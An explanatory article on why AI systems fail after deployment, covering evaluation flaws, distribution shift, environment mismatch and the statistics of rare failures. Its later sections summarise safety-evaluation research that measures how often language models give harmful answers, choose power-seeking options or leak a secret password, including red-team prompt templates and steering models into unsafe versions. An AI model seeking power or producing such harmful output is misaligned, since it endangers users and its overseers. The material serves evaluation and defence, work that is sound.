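# Faulty evaluation or unfamiliar tasks: how to tell why an AI system misbehaves after deployment

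## What are the two explanations, and can both be true of one failure?

Developers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems before release and rely on the results when deciding whether to deploy them, or put them into use. A test usually consists of a set of cases, a rule for scoring the system's output on each case, and a summary figure such as the share of cases the system got right. Systems that do well on such tests sometimes misbehave after deployment, either by failing at the task or by doing something their developers wanted to rule out. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and found that systems with strong scores on standard benchmarks (public tests that many developers share) were often unreliable in practice. Some problems may appear only in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives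 the example of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) relying on outdated information.

John Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives two explanations for why a system might behave unexpectedly after deployment. One is "a failure in the evaluation methodology", such as too little testing or misapplied statistics. The other is an out-of-distribution error, in which the tasks differ from those the system learned from. Burden holds that the evaluation process has failed in either case. The two explanations still point to different repairs, which are fixing the evaluation method in the first case and training the system on more varied tasks in the second.

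### Burden's notation

Burden's running example is a system that finds its way through mazes. The task, $M$, is a set of mazes, and each maze is an instance, $\mu$, defined by a list of parameters (width, height, wall layout and goal position). The distribution $p_M$ describes how often each maze turns up. It may reflect how common each kind of maze naturally is, or an evaluator may choose it, for example to leave out mazes with no solution.

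When a system $\pi$ attempts a maze, it produces a response $R(\pi,\mu)$, a number such as 1 for reaching the goal within the time limit and 0 for anything else. Burden allows the response to hold several numbers at once, so that an evaluator can record safety alongside performance. Many systems behave differently from one run to the next, so Burden works with the expected response, $\psi(\pi,\mu) = \mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$, which for one maze is the system's long-run success rate on it. Averaging over mazes, with each weighted by how often it occurs, gives the system's performance on the whole task:

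$$\Psi(\pi, M) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim p_M}[\psi(\pi,\mu)]$$

Nobody can run a system on every possible maze. The evaluator therefore draws $N$ of them, runs the system on each (ideally more than once) and takes the sample mean:

$$\hat{\Psi} = \frac{\hat{\psi}(\pi,\mu_1) + \hat{\psi}(\pi,\mu_2) + \dots + \hat{\psi}(\pi,\mu_N)}{N}$$

The hats mark quantities that the evaluator estimates from observed runs. If $R$ is 1 whenever some unwanted behaviour occurs, the same formula estimates a failure rate.

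Suppose that a system solves 98% of small mazes and 40% of large ones. On a mix with nine small mazes in ten, its performance is 92%. On a mix with three small mazes in ten it is 57%, although nothing about the system has changed. A score therefore describes a system together with a distribution, and a sample mean estimates performance on whichever distribution the evaluator sampled. The gap between performance in use and the score from a test has two parts:

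$$\Psi_{\text{deploy}} - \hat{\Psi}_{\text{test}} = (\Psi_{\text{deploy}} - \Psi_{\text{test}}) + (\Psi_{\text{test}} - \hat{\Psi}_{\text{test}})$$

The second bracket is sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from, and it tends to shrink as the evaluator adds cases. The first bracket comes from the difference between the mix of tasks in the test and the mix in use, so adding cases doesn't change it. The equation assumes that the scoring is correct and that the system runs the same way in both settings. The mix of tasks in training isn't in the equation, but training matters earlier because it shapes which mazes the system can solve.

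### Three distributions and five arrangements

Burden describes an out-of-distribution error as a case where $p_M$ "during testing/deployment" differs from $p_M$ during training. This wording groups testing with deployment, whereas much machine-learning practice groups it with training. Developers commonly set aside a random part of their data before training and test the finished model on that part. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that these held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, and the standard theory assumes that the cases met in deployment will follow that distribution too. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) stresses the distinction between testing and deployment because the test data are often a random split of the training data, while deployment data can come from another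 source.

Sources disagree on what a test set should represent. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines testing as a laboratory setup that closely mimics deployment, which fits Burden's slash. A forum post, *The true test dataset for a generalised task*, reports the opposite convention, that a test set is useless unless it comes from the training distribution, but argues against applying this to general tasks. Part of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) defines its problem with only two distributions, training and test, so "test" covers whatever the model meets after training.

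It is safer to distinguish three distributions: the training distribution, which the system learned from; the test distribution, which the evaluator sampled; and the deployment distribution, which the system's inputs come from in use. A distribution shift is a difference between two of these, so the term is vague unless one names the two. The three distributions can match or differ in five ways.

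| Arrangement | Mazes in training | Mazes in the test | Mazes in use | Would a large, well-scored test reveal the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | small | small | small | Yes |
| Only training differs | small | large | large | Yes |
| Only the test differs | large | small | large | Not reliably |
| Only deployment differs | small | small | large | Not reliably |
| All differ | small | medium | large | Depends on how medium mazes relate to large ones |

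If all three distributions are equal, any failure in use happens on familiar tasks. The system never learned to solve some of the small mazes, and a test with enough small mazes would have shown how often it gets stuck. Developers who are surprised by such a failure ran too few test cases, misread the statistics or scored the outputs badly.

If only training differs, the mazes in use are unfamiliar to the system, but the test contains the same kind of maze, so a large test with sound scoring exposes the weakness before release. Burden's wording literally describes this arrangement. On that reading, an out-of-distribution failure that surprises developers nearly always involves a methodological failure too, so "alternatively" is an awkward way for Burden to introduce the second explanation. Matching a test to real use takes work, however. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026),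 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, approximated it by taking real conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details, and having the unreleased model write the next reply.

In the less intuitive case, only the test differs. The system meets familiar mazes in use, but the evaluator's sample came from somewhere else. This can happen when evaluators write their cases by hand or pick prompts that they expect to cause trouble. Williams and colleagues describe such tests as measuring behaviour on a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs, though they also defend them as a way to stress-test situations that are very rare in ordinary use. Enlarging such a test gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Hard prompts tend to overstate the failure rate in everyday use, and easy mazes understate it. Although the inputs shift between test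 and deployment, there is no out-of-distribution failure, because the system is dealing with the tasks it trained on.

*When not to use machine learning* (2022) describes a case where the training and test data match but the deployment data differs. Developers fit a model to one database and test it on separate examples from the same database, where it will probably do well. They then apply it to a second database that overlaps only partly with the first. A held-out test guards well against a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not against this difference between databases. Similarly, testing on ten thousand more small mazes would only make everyone more confident in a figure that does not apply to large ones.

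One response, proposed in *The true test dataset for a generalised task*, is to draw test cases from as far outside the training distribution as possible while staying within the task. If the task is to describe what any computer program does, developers could train on Python programs and test on Java programs. Success on Java is better evidence of a general skill than success on more Python, but the deployment may involve something different from both. The post points to WILDS, a collection of benchmarks with ready-made splits of this sort, such as images of tumours from different hospitals. It also warns that developers can use such a test only once or a few times, because repeated tuning against it fits the system to the new distribution.

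Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, and people use them for almost anything, so all three distributions probably differ in most cases. Burden's discussion of HELM, a broad benchmark for these models, shows how much they can differ. HELM's only dataset for sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is favourable or unfavourable) consists of film reviews in English. A good score shows some competence with film reviews, but a company that wants to sort complaints from bank customers learns rather little from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general rule that good results on observed data carry over to a new distribution only if some relation holds between the two, and adds that the theory can make this assumption explicit but cannot remove it.

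The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reports that the ranking of image-recognition models on ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled pictures, largely holds on other datasets. Researchers built a dataset named ImageNot to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, trained the main model designs on it from scratch, and got the same ranking. Accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Because researchers retrained the designs on the new data, the ImageNot result is weaker evidence about a finished model that moves to new tasks. Still, these findings suggest that a benchmark can be a fair guide to which of two models is better even if it poorly predicts the better one's failure rate, which a decision about safe deployment usually requires.

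Working out which arrangement applies is harder than the table suggests. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a single training distribution is too coarse an idea for models trained in several stages, each with its own data. An input can be familiar from one stage but not another. For example, a request in a minority language might resemble plenty of text from the first, broad stage but nothing from the later stage in which the model learned to refuse dangerous requests. Outsiders often cannot inspect the data from the first stage, especially for proprietary models.

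Finding a difference between training and use is also not enough to explain a failure, because almost every deployment has some difference and the system usually copes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes this point and adds that inputs can look familiar even when the relationship between input and correct answer has changed. Calling a failure "out-of-distribution" is therefore a claim that the difference caused it, and the investigator has to support that claim separately from showing that the difference exists.

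### Two questions about one failure

Burden's two explanations can both be true of one failure because they answer different questions. Unfamiliar tasks can explain why the system failed, and a faulty test can explain why its developers released it without knowing about the weakness. For example, a program that cannot handle large mazes has that weakness however thoroughly its developers test it. Quality engineers in manufacturing make a similar distinction when they trace a defect. They look for its root cause and, separately, for the "escape point", the earliest check that should have caught the defect but did not.

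Suppose a system trained on small mazes fails on every large one, and 5% of the mazes in use are large. If the evaluator draws 20 test mazes from exactly the mix in use, the chance that none of them is large is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The system may well then get a perfect score and fail on one maze in twenty after release. Both explanations are true of this failure, because the system fails on large mazes that are unfamiliar to it, and its developers didn't know because they tested too few cases. With 200 test mazes, the chance of missing the problem would have been below one in 20,000, but the system would have been just as bad at large mazes.

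The methodological label can also apply on its own. If the system had got stuck on 5% of the small mazes it trained on, a test of 20 mazes could have missed that too, and the system would have failed because it had learned a familiar task imperfectly.

It is more debatable whether the out-of-distribution label can apply on its own. Suppose developers run a large held-out test on small mazes and then deploy the system on large ones. The number of cases, the statistics and the scoring may all be sound, and the score is accurate for small mazes, but someone still took it as evidence about large ones. Two terms from the theory of psychological testing help explain what went wrong.

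Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Burden imagines a program that cannot judge sentiment but scores well on film reviews by identifying the film and looking up its average rating online. Its scores measure something other than sentiment analysis. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. Burden's example is a dog that takes an intelligence test designed for people and scores zero, partly because it cannot read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that evidence for one kind of validity does not establish the other.

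Writers draw the boundary between construct and external validity differently. Burden follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating external validity as part of construct validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) divides construct validity into several properties, including whether the test's tasks cover the relevant domain and whether its scores support claims about behaviour in deployment. *Are We Learning Yet* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) draws on 107 papers that review evaluation practice across machine learning. It sorts the faults into problems of internal validity, which arise within a single benchmark (an undersized test set, for example), and problems of external validity, which concern whether progress on the benchmark carries over to other problems. Under the narrow definitions of both terms, the test of the program that looks up ratings lacked construct validity because it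 scored the wrong thing, so this was an evaluation methodology failure. The held-out maze test did measure performance on the kind of mazes it sampled, but its result lacked external validity for large mazes.

Whether the evaluation was faulty still depends on what the developers said it was for. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a cap on tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. If developers say a benchmark measures what an agent is capable of, a tight cap can make the score wrong. If they say it measures only how this agent performs with these tools under this cap, the score is right, and the problem arises when someone applies it to a deployment with a different cap. Similarly, the held-out maze test supports the claim that the system solves small mazes. Developers who claimed that it solves mazes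 in general did have a faulty evaluation, however good their statistics were.

### When the surroundings differ

Some failures come from environment mismatch, in which the software, settings or tools around the model differ between testing and use. The model and the requests are the same, and the failure involves neither an unfamiliar task nor a small or badly scored test.

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic began mistakenly sending some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes users' complaints at the time solely to this and two other infrastructure bugs. Its explanation does not involve any change in what users asked for.

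Smaller discrepancies are common. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several "silent bugs" that change results without an error message: a prompt format different from the one used in training, a different setting for output randomness, hardware that calculates at a different precision, and a server that cuts off the end of a long prompt. Any of these can make the model look less capable than it is. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes a timing fault that silently dropped earlier turns of a conversation before the text reached the model. The model responded properly to the text it received, so a benchmark that tests only the model would not have detected the fault.

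The effect can be large enough to matter for decisions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results for one Claude model on one set of programming tasks under six limits on computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Raising the allowance to about three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes, and success rates stayed within the range of noise. Beyond that level, the agent began to solve tasks it could not solve before, because it could install large software packages or run memory-intensive checks. A developer who tests with generous limits and deploys with tight ones should expect a lower success rate, even if every task in use also appeared in the test. Similarly, Williams and colleagues found that the largest errors in their forecasts came mostly from differences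 between the simulated and the real environment, and much less from changes in the conversations.

One could force environment mismatch into Burden's notation in two ways. Burden remarks that if one list of parameters describes two different instances, the task description is missing a parameter. One could therefore add the memory limit to width and height on the list, which would make the mismatch a shift between the test and deployment distributions. Or one could count the servers as part of the system $\pi$, in which case the developers tested one system and released another. Both descriptions are consistent, but they obscure what an investigator most needs to know, which is what to repair. Neither more varied training data nor a larger test on properly working servers will correct a routing error.

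In these cases too, a methodological failure can be part of the reason nobody knew. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had not captured the degradation users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its remedies included tests that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and continuous quality tests on the systems that serve its users.

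## How much can a fair but small test miss?

Suppose a model runs on the same servers with the same settings in testing and in use, and the grader (the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure) makes no mistakes. Suppose also that the evaluator draws every test case at random from the deployment distribution. These conditions rule out environment mismatch, bad scoring and a shift between the test and deployment distributions. Unexpected failures can still occur after deployment, because a small sample may contain no example of a rare failure.

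### What a clean test rules out

Let $p$ be the system's true failure rate in the deployment distribution. Each test case passes with probability $1-p$, so if the $n$ cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure at all is

$$P(\text{no failures}) = (1-p)^n$$

Even a bad system therefore has some chance of a clean test, though the chance shrinks quickly as $p$ or $n$ grows. The usual way to summarise a clean test is to give the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives the exact 95% upper bound:

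$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$, the condition becomes $-np \approx -3$, or $p_{\max} \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 20 clean cases, the exact bound is 13.9% and the rule gives 15%. After 1,000 clean cases, both are about 0.3%. An evaluator who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6.

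A failure rate below the 0.3% bound can still mean many failures after release. If the true rate is 0.2%, a test of 1,000 cases has a 13.5% chance ($0.998^{1000}$) of finding no failures. At that rate, the system would fail about 2,000 times in every million uses.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in 1,000 cases | Expected failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90.5% | 100 |
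| 0.05% | 60.6% | 500 |
| 0.1% | 36.8% | 1,000 |
| 0.2% | 13.5% | 2,000 |
| 0.3% | 5.0% | 3,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 5,000 |

The 95% describes the procedure and not any one system. Of all systems with a true failure rate above 0.3%, fewer than one in twenty would get through a 1,000-case test without a failure. It does not follow that a system which got through has a 95% probability of a rate below 0.3%, since that also depends on how many bad systems developers put forward in the first place. The number of behaviours under test matters too. Developers who check for 20 unrelated behaviours, each with a true rate of 0.2%, should expect clean results for two or three of them. (The familiar error bar of two standard errors on either side is no help here, because it has zero width when a sample contains no failures.)

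How large a test needs to be depends on the size of the deployment. After $n$ clean cases, the bound allows for about $3N/n$ failures in $N$ uses. To lower that to one expected failure, a developer would need a clean test three times as large as the whole deployment, which is infeasible for a popular chat model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of missing this failure, but ten billion prompts in deployment would produce it about a hundred times.

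### Why more testing runs out

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In civil aviation, certain critical equipment must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this limit still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

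In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA worked out what it would take to verify a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails about once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. One failure would still give only a crude estimate of the rate.

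Reliability improves as developers fix the faults that testing finds, but progress slows down. Butler and Finelli took a program from an earlier experiment, whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as testers removed bugs, and extrapolated the trend. The program would reach the target after 23 removals, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that appear most often get fixed first, while the rare ones that remain take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so developers have to re-establish some of their confidence after every change.

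Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much a clean run supports a prediction. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system with $t_0$ failure-free hours behind it will last a further $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a thousand hours without failure, the system therefore has a 50% chance of lasting the next thousand hours, and only about a 0.1% chance of lasting the next million. An observer who starts with more confidence in the system can reach a stronger conclusion, but that initial confidence needs its own evidence. A good record with earlier products adds only limited support. If all ten previous products met the target, similar reasoning gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it, and only if the products are alike.

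This matters more the rarer the failure is. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. In reality some fatal crashes would occur, and estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. The same hundred cars would need some 400 years to drive that far. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would still have to drive as many miles. Reported injuries, however, are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would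 be enough to show that driverless cars are no worse in that respect.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what testing can show depends on how much testing someone can afford, and that cheap simulation has raised it. They reject the fixed numerical ceiling that readers have often attributed to them. They add that once tests become very large, doubts about the test equipment and the grader start to matter more than the number of cases. For example, a grader that overlooks one kind of failure will keep overlooking it no matter how many cases are added.

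### Forecasting from near misses

All these calculations record a test case as a pass or a fail. A language model can provide more information because it usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, taking the most likely next token at each step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. If a request draws a harmful answer only once in 10,000 attempts, an ordinary test would probably count it as a pass, even though the model can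 fail it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses near misses to forecast failures that a test does not contain. The method starts from the elicitation probability, $p_{\text{elicit}}(x)$, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to query $x$ shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability varies enormously between queries, and much of the risk often comes from the few queries where it is highest.

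The forecast therefore concerns how high those values go. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds:

$$P_x[\,p_{\text{elicit}}(x) \ge Q(n)\,] = \frac{1}{n}$$

$Q(100)$ is the level of the one-in-a-hundred query, and a deployment of 100,000 queries will typically contain a query at around $Q(100{,}000)$. A test with 1,000 queries gives direct estimates only up to about $Q(1{,}000)$, so anything beyond that must be extrapolated.

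To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p_{\text{elicit}})$, which rises with the probability. They then borrow from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random draws follows one of three families of distribution, of which the Gumbel is one. If the Gumbel applies, the share $S(\psi)$ of queries that score above $\psi$ falls off in a simple way at the top end, with $a$ negative:

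$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting $S = 1/n$ and solving gives the forecast score, which they convert back into a probability:

$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}$$

There is no proof that the Gumbel is the right family here. Jones and colleagues motivate the choice by analogy with language models, whose error on held-out text falls in a regular way as developers train them with more computation. They then check how well the line fits.

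Suppose, for illustration, that the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the one-in-1,000 query has $10^{-4}$. Extrapolating along a straight line in $\psi$ multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds, for each tenfold increase in $n$. The forecast elicitation probability is then about 0.2% for the one-in-10,000 query, 1.7% for the one-in-100,000 query and 6.5% for the one-in-a-million query. A test that sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no misbehavior.

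Jones and colleagues use these values to forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the queries in a deployment. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the $n$ queries once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - p_{\text{elicit}}(x_i)\bigr)$$

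The total risk can be high even if no single query looks dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### How good the forecasts were

To check the method on deployments whose outcome they could measure, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, forecast the worst-query risk from each test set, and compared it with the highest elicitation probability in the matching deployment set. They tested two versions of Claude and their base models. Sampling enough answers to estimate every elicitation probability takes a lot of compute, so most experiments instead used the probability that the model produces one particular sentence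 containing the dangerous information.

This design assumes that the distribution of queries doesn't shift between test and deployment. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that such a shift can cause failures in practice, but they draw both sets of queries from the same pool, so the sets differ systematically only in size. When the larger set contains a far more dangerous query than any in the smaller one, the explanation is that it has more queries.

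The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. A higher figure, 86%, applies only to misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts of behaviour frequency were more accurate, with an average error of about a factor of six, compared with a factor of several thousand for the bell-curve method.

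Two further experiments were closer to realistic use. In the first, Jones and colleagues dropped the fixed sentence, sampled 100 or 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and checked each for a telltale keyword. The average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though samples of that size can detect only fairly large probabilities. In the second, they generated 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job) and measured how often the model chose options such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions. The forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases a developer would care about most, where no prompt in the test had made the unwanted choice more likely than not.

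The forecasts tended to overstate the risk, but 34% of them were still too low. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, and the bell curve was too low 72% of the time. Overstating the risk is the better error, because it may create some unnecessary work for a developer, while understating it gives false reassurance. But the experiments extrapolated over less than three orders of magnitude, whereas going from a thousand test queries to a billion in use spans six.

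### When the extrapolation fails

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the method's tendency to overestimate risk to the probabilities it assigns to the top scores. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event. On a logarithmic scale, the highest score is rarer than that on average, so the fitted line climbs too steeply and the forecast is too high. A different rule for assigning these probabilities would remove this bias. Other errors depend on the model. If the true tail bends away from a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the test happens to lack a rare and dangerous kind of query that appears in use, the line is fitted only to common queries and the forecast can be much too low.

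They tested this on 85,601 real user prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for all eleven models they tried. At each model's worst size, the true worst-case probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. These are the method's least favorable results, because 44 prompts is a very small test and the deployment size was chosen to give the largest error for each model. With 5,000 test prompts and a deployment ten times as large, the average forecast was too high on four of the five measures they tried, which included reply length and toxicity. The forecasts therefore err on the side of caution in some settings, but a developer can't rely on this as a safety margin.

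The missing kind of query also blurs the line between a small sample and a shift. Suppose that a rare kind makes up a share $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$ of the test distribution and $\varepsilon_{\text{deploy}}$ of the deployment distribution. The chance that $M$ test cases contain none of it while $N$ cases in use contain at least one is

$$(1-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})^M\,\bigl[1-(1-\varepsilon_{\text{deploy}})^N\bigr]$$

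When the two shares are equal, a miss is bad luck in sampling. A miss becomes more likely as $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$ falls, and at zero the test distribution leaves out that kind of case entirely. Schwarzer and Niekum call the two situations "endpoints of one continuum". An investigator who has only the clean test result cannot tell where on this continuum a failure lies. Drawing many more cases from the same source can help, because a failure that then appears is one the original test could have caught.

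They propose training the model until the extrapolation becomes accurate, rather than changing the forecast. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They used models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They also warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

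Angell and colleagues deal with a different weakness, the use of one fixed sentence to stand for every harmful answer. They adjust a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version $q$ of the original model $p$, sample $k$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ from the unsafe version, and correct for the difference:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{elicit}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

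Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, so a harmful answer that the original model would rarely give counts for little. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling and can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, but it requires access to the model's internals. It also showed that harmless rewordings of a request often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues then predicted the worst-case risk on unseen queries with good results, but their deployment set was only a little over twice the size of their test set. This was a much shorter extrapolation than the ones Jones and colleagues attempted.

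Another approach gains precision by giving up the fair sample. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from an artificial distribution and approach a rare event in stages. They keep the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, generate more prompts whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeat until they reach the rare event. Multiplying the shares of prompts kept at each stage gives the event's probability, so keeping one in ten at each of three stages would put it at one in 1,000. With as few as 200 prompts, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. They caution that the results apply to their artificial prompts and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues do,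 provides a realistic mix of prompts, but the sample is too small to measure the rarest failures.

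## How can bad statistics or scoring make a test mislead?

Even with plenty of suitable test cases, evaluators can report a wrong figure if they score or analyse the results badly. Adding more cases of the same kind does little to fix such errors.

### Error bars for rare failures

Evaluators who put an error bar on a failure rate usually rely on the normal approximation, which treats the sample mean as if it followed a bell curve. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ cases failed, the 95% interval is

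$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked this formula by simulation. They drew true success rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 20,000 artificial test results at each of four sample sizes, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 cases, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

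Results are much worse than that average for rare failures, because the interval has zero width when a sample contains none. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 cases has a 37% chance of finding no failures, and the interval then misses the true rate. Overall, the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. A test of 1,000 cases does no better when the true rate is 0.1%, because the expected number of failures is still one. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the observed results, has the same problem, because a sample without failures has none to redraw. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against using it for tests of fewer than 100 cases.

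Better formulas than the normal approximation are easy to apply. The Wilson interval corrects the approximation for failure rates near 0 and 1, the Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities, and a simple Bayesian interval starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely.

| Method (95%, two-sided) | No failures in 100 cases | One failure in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −1.0% to 3.0% |
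| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.6% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| Bayesian | 0.03% to 3.6% | 0.2% to 5.4% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval, because Clopper-Pearson tends to be wider than necessary.

This fault is easy to spot afterwards. A published interval that has zero width or includes negative failure rates reveals it, and anyone who knows the number of failures and the number of cases can recompute the interval. If the failure rate in use falls inside the corrected interval, the test result gives no reason to think anything changed after release. Often, though, no interval was published. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

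### Cases that repeat each other

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. In practice, evaluators often write a limited number of templates and fill each one with different names or figures, or ask several questions about the same document. A model that fails one variant will probably fail the others, so ten variants tell the evaluator less than ten unrelated cases would. If each template supplies $m$ cases, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same template, the effective number of cases is roughly

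$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. Qiu (2026) measured it in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems with many variants per template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and scored a small mathematics model on them. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. The usual interval stayed about 13.5 points wide, so the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. The correlation between variants of the same template was about 0.74, so the 100 problems from ten templates gave only about as much information as 13 independent ones.

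Safety tests have the same weakness. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that evaluators generate many adversarial prompts from a modest number of templates, and that with 25 prompts per template, even a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template gives a design effect of 3.4. A test of 1,000 such prompts with no failures is then equivalent to about 294 independent prompts, which raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to about 1%. The 1% figure is approximate because an exact bound needs a model of how results cluster. In the extreme case where the 25 prompts always pass or fail together, the evaluator has only 40 independent cases, and the upper bound is 7.2%.

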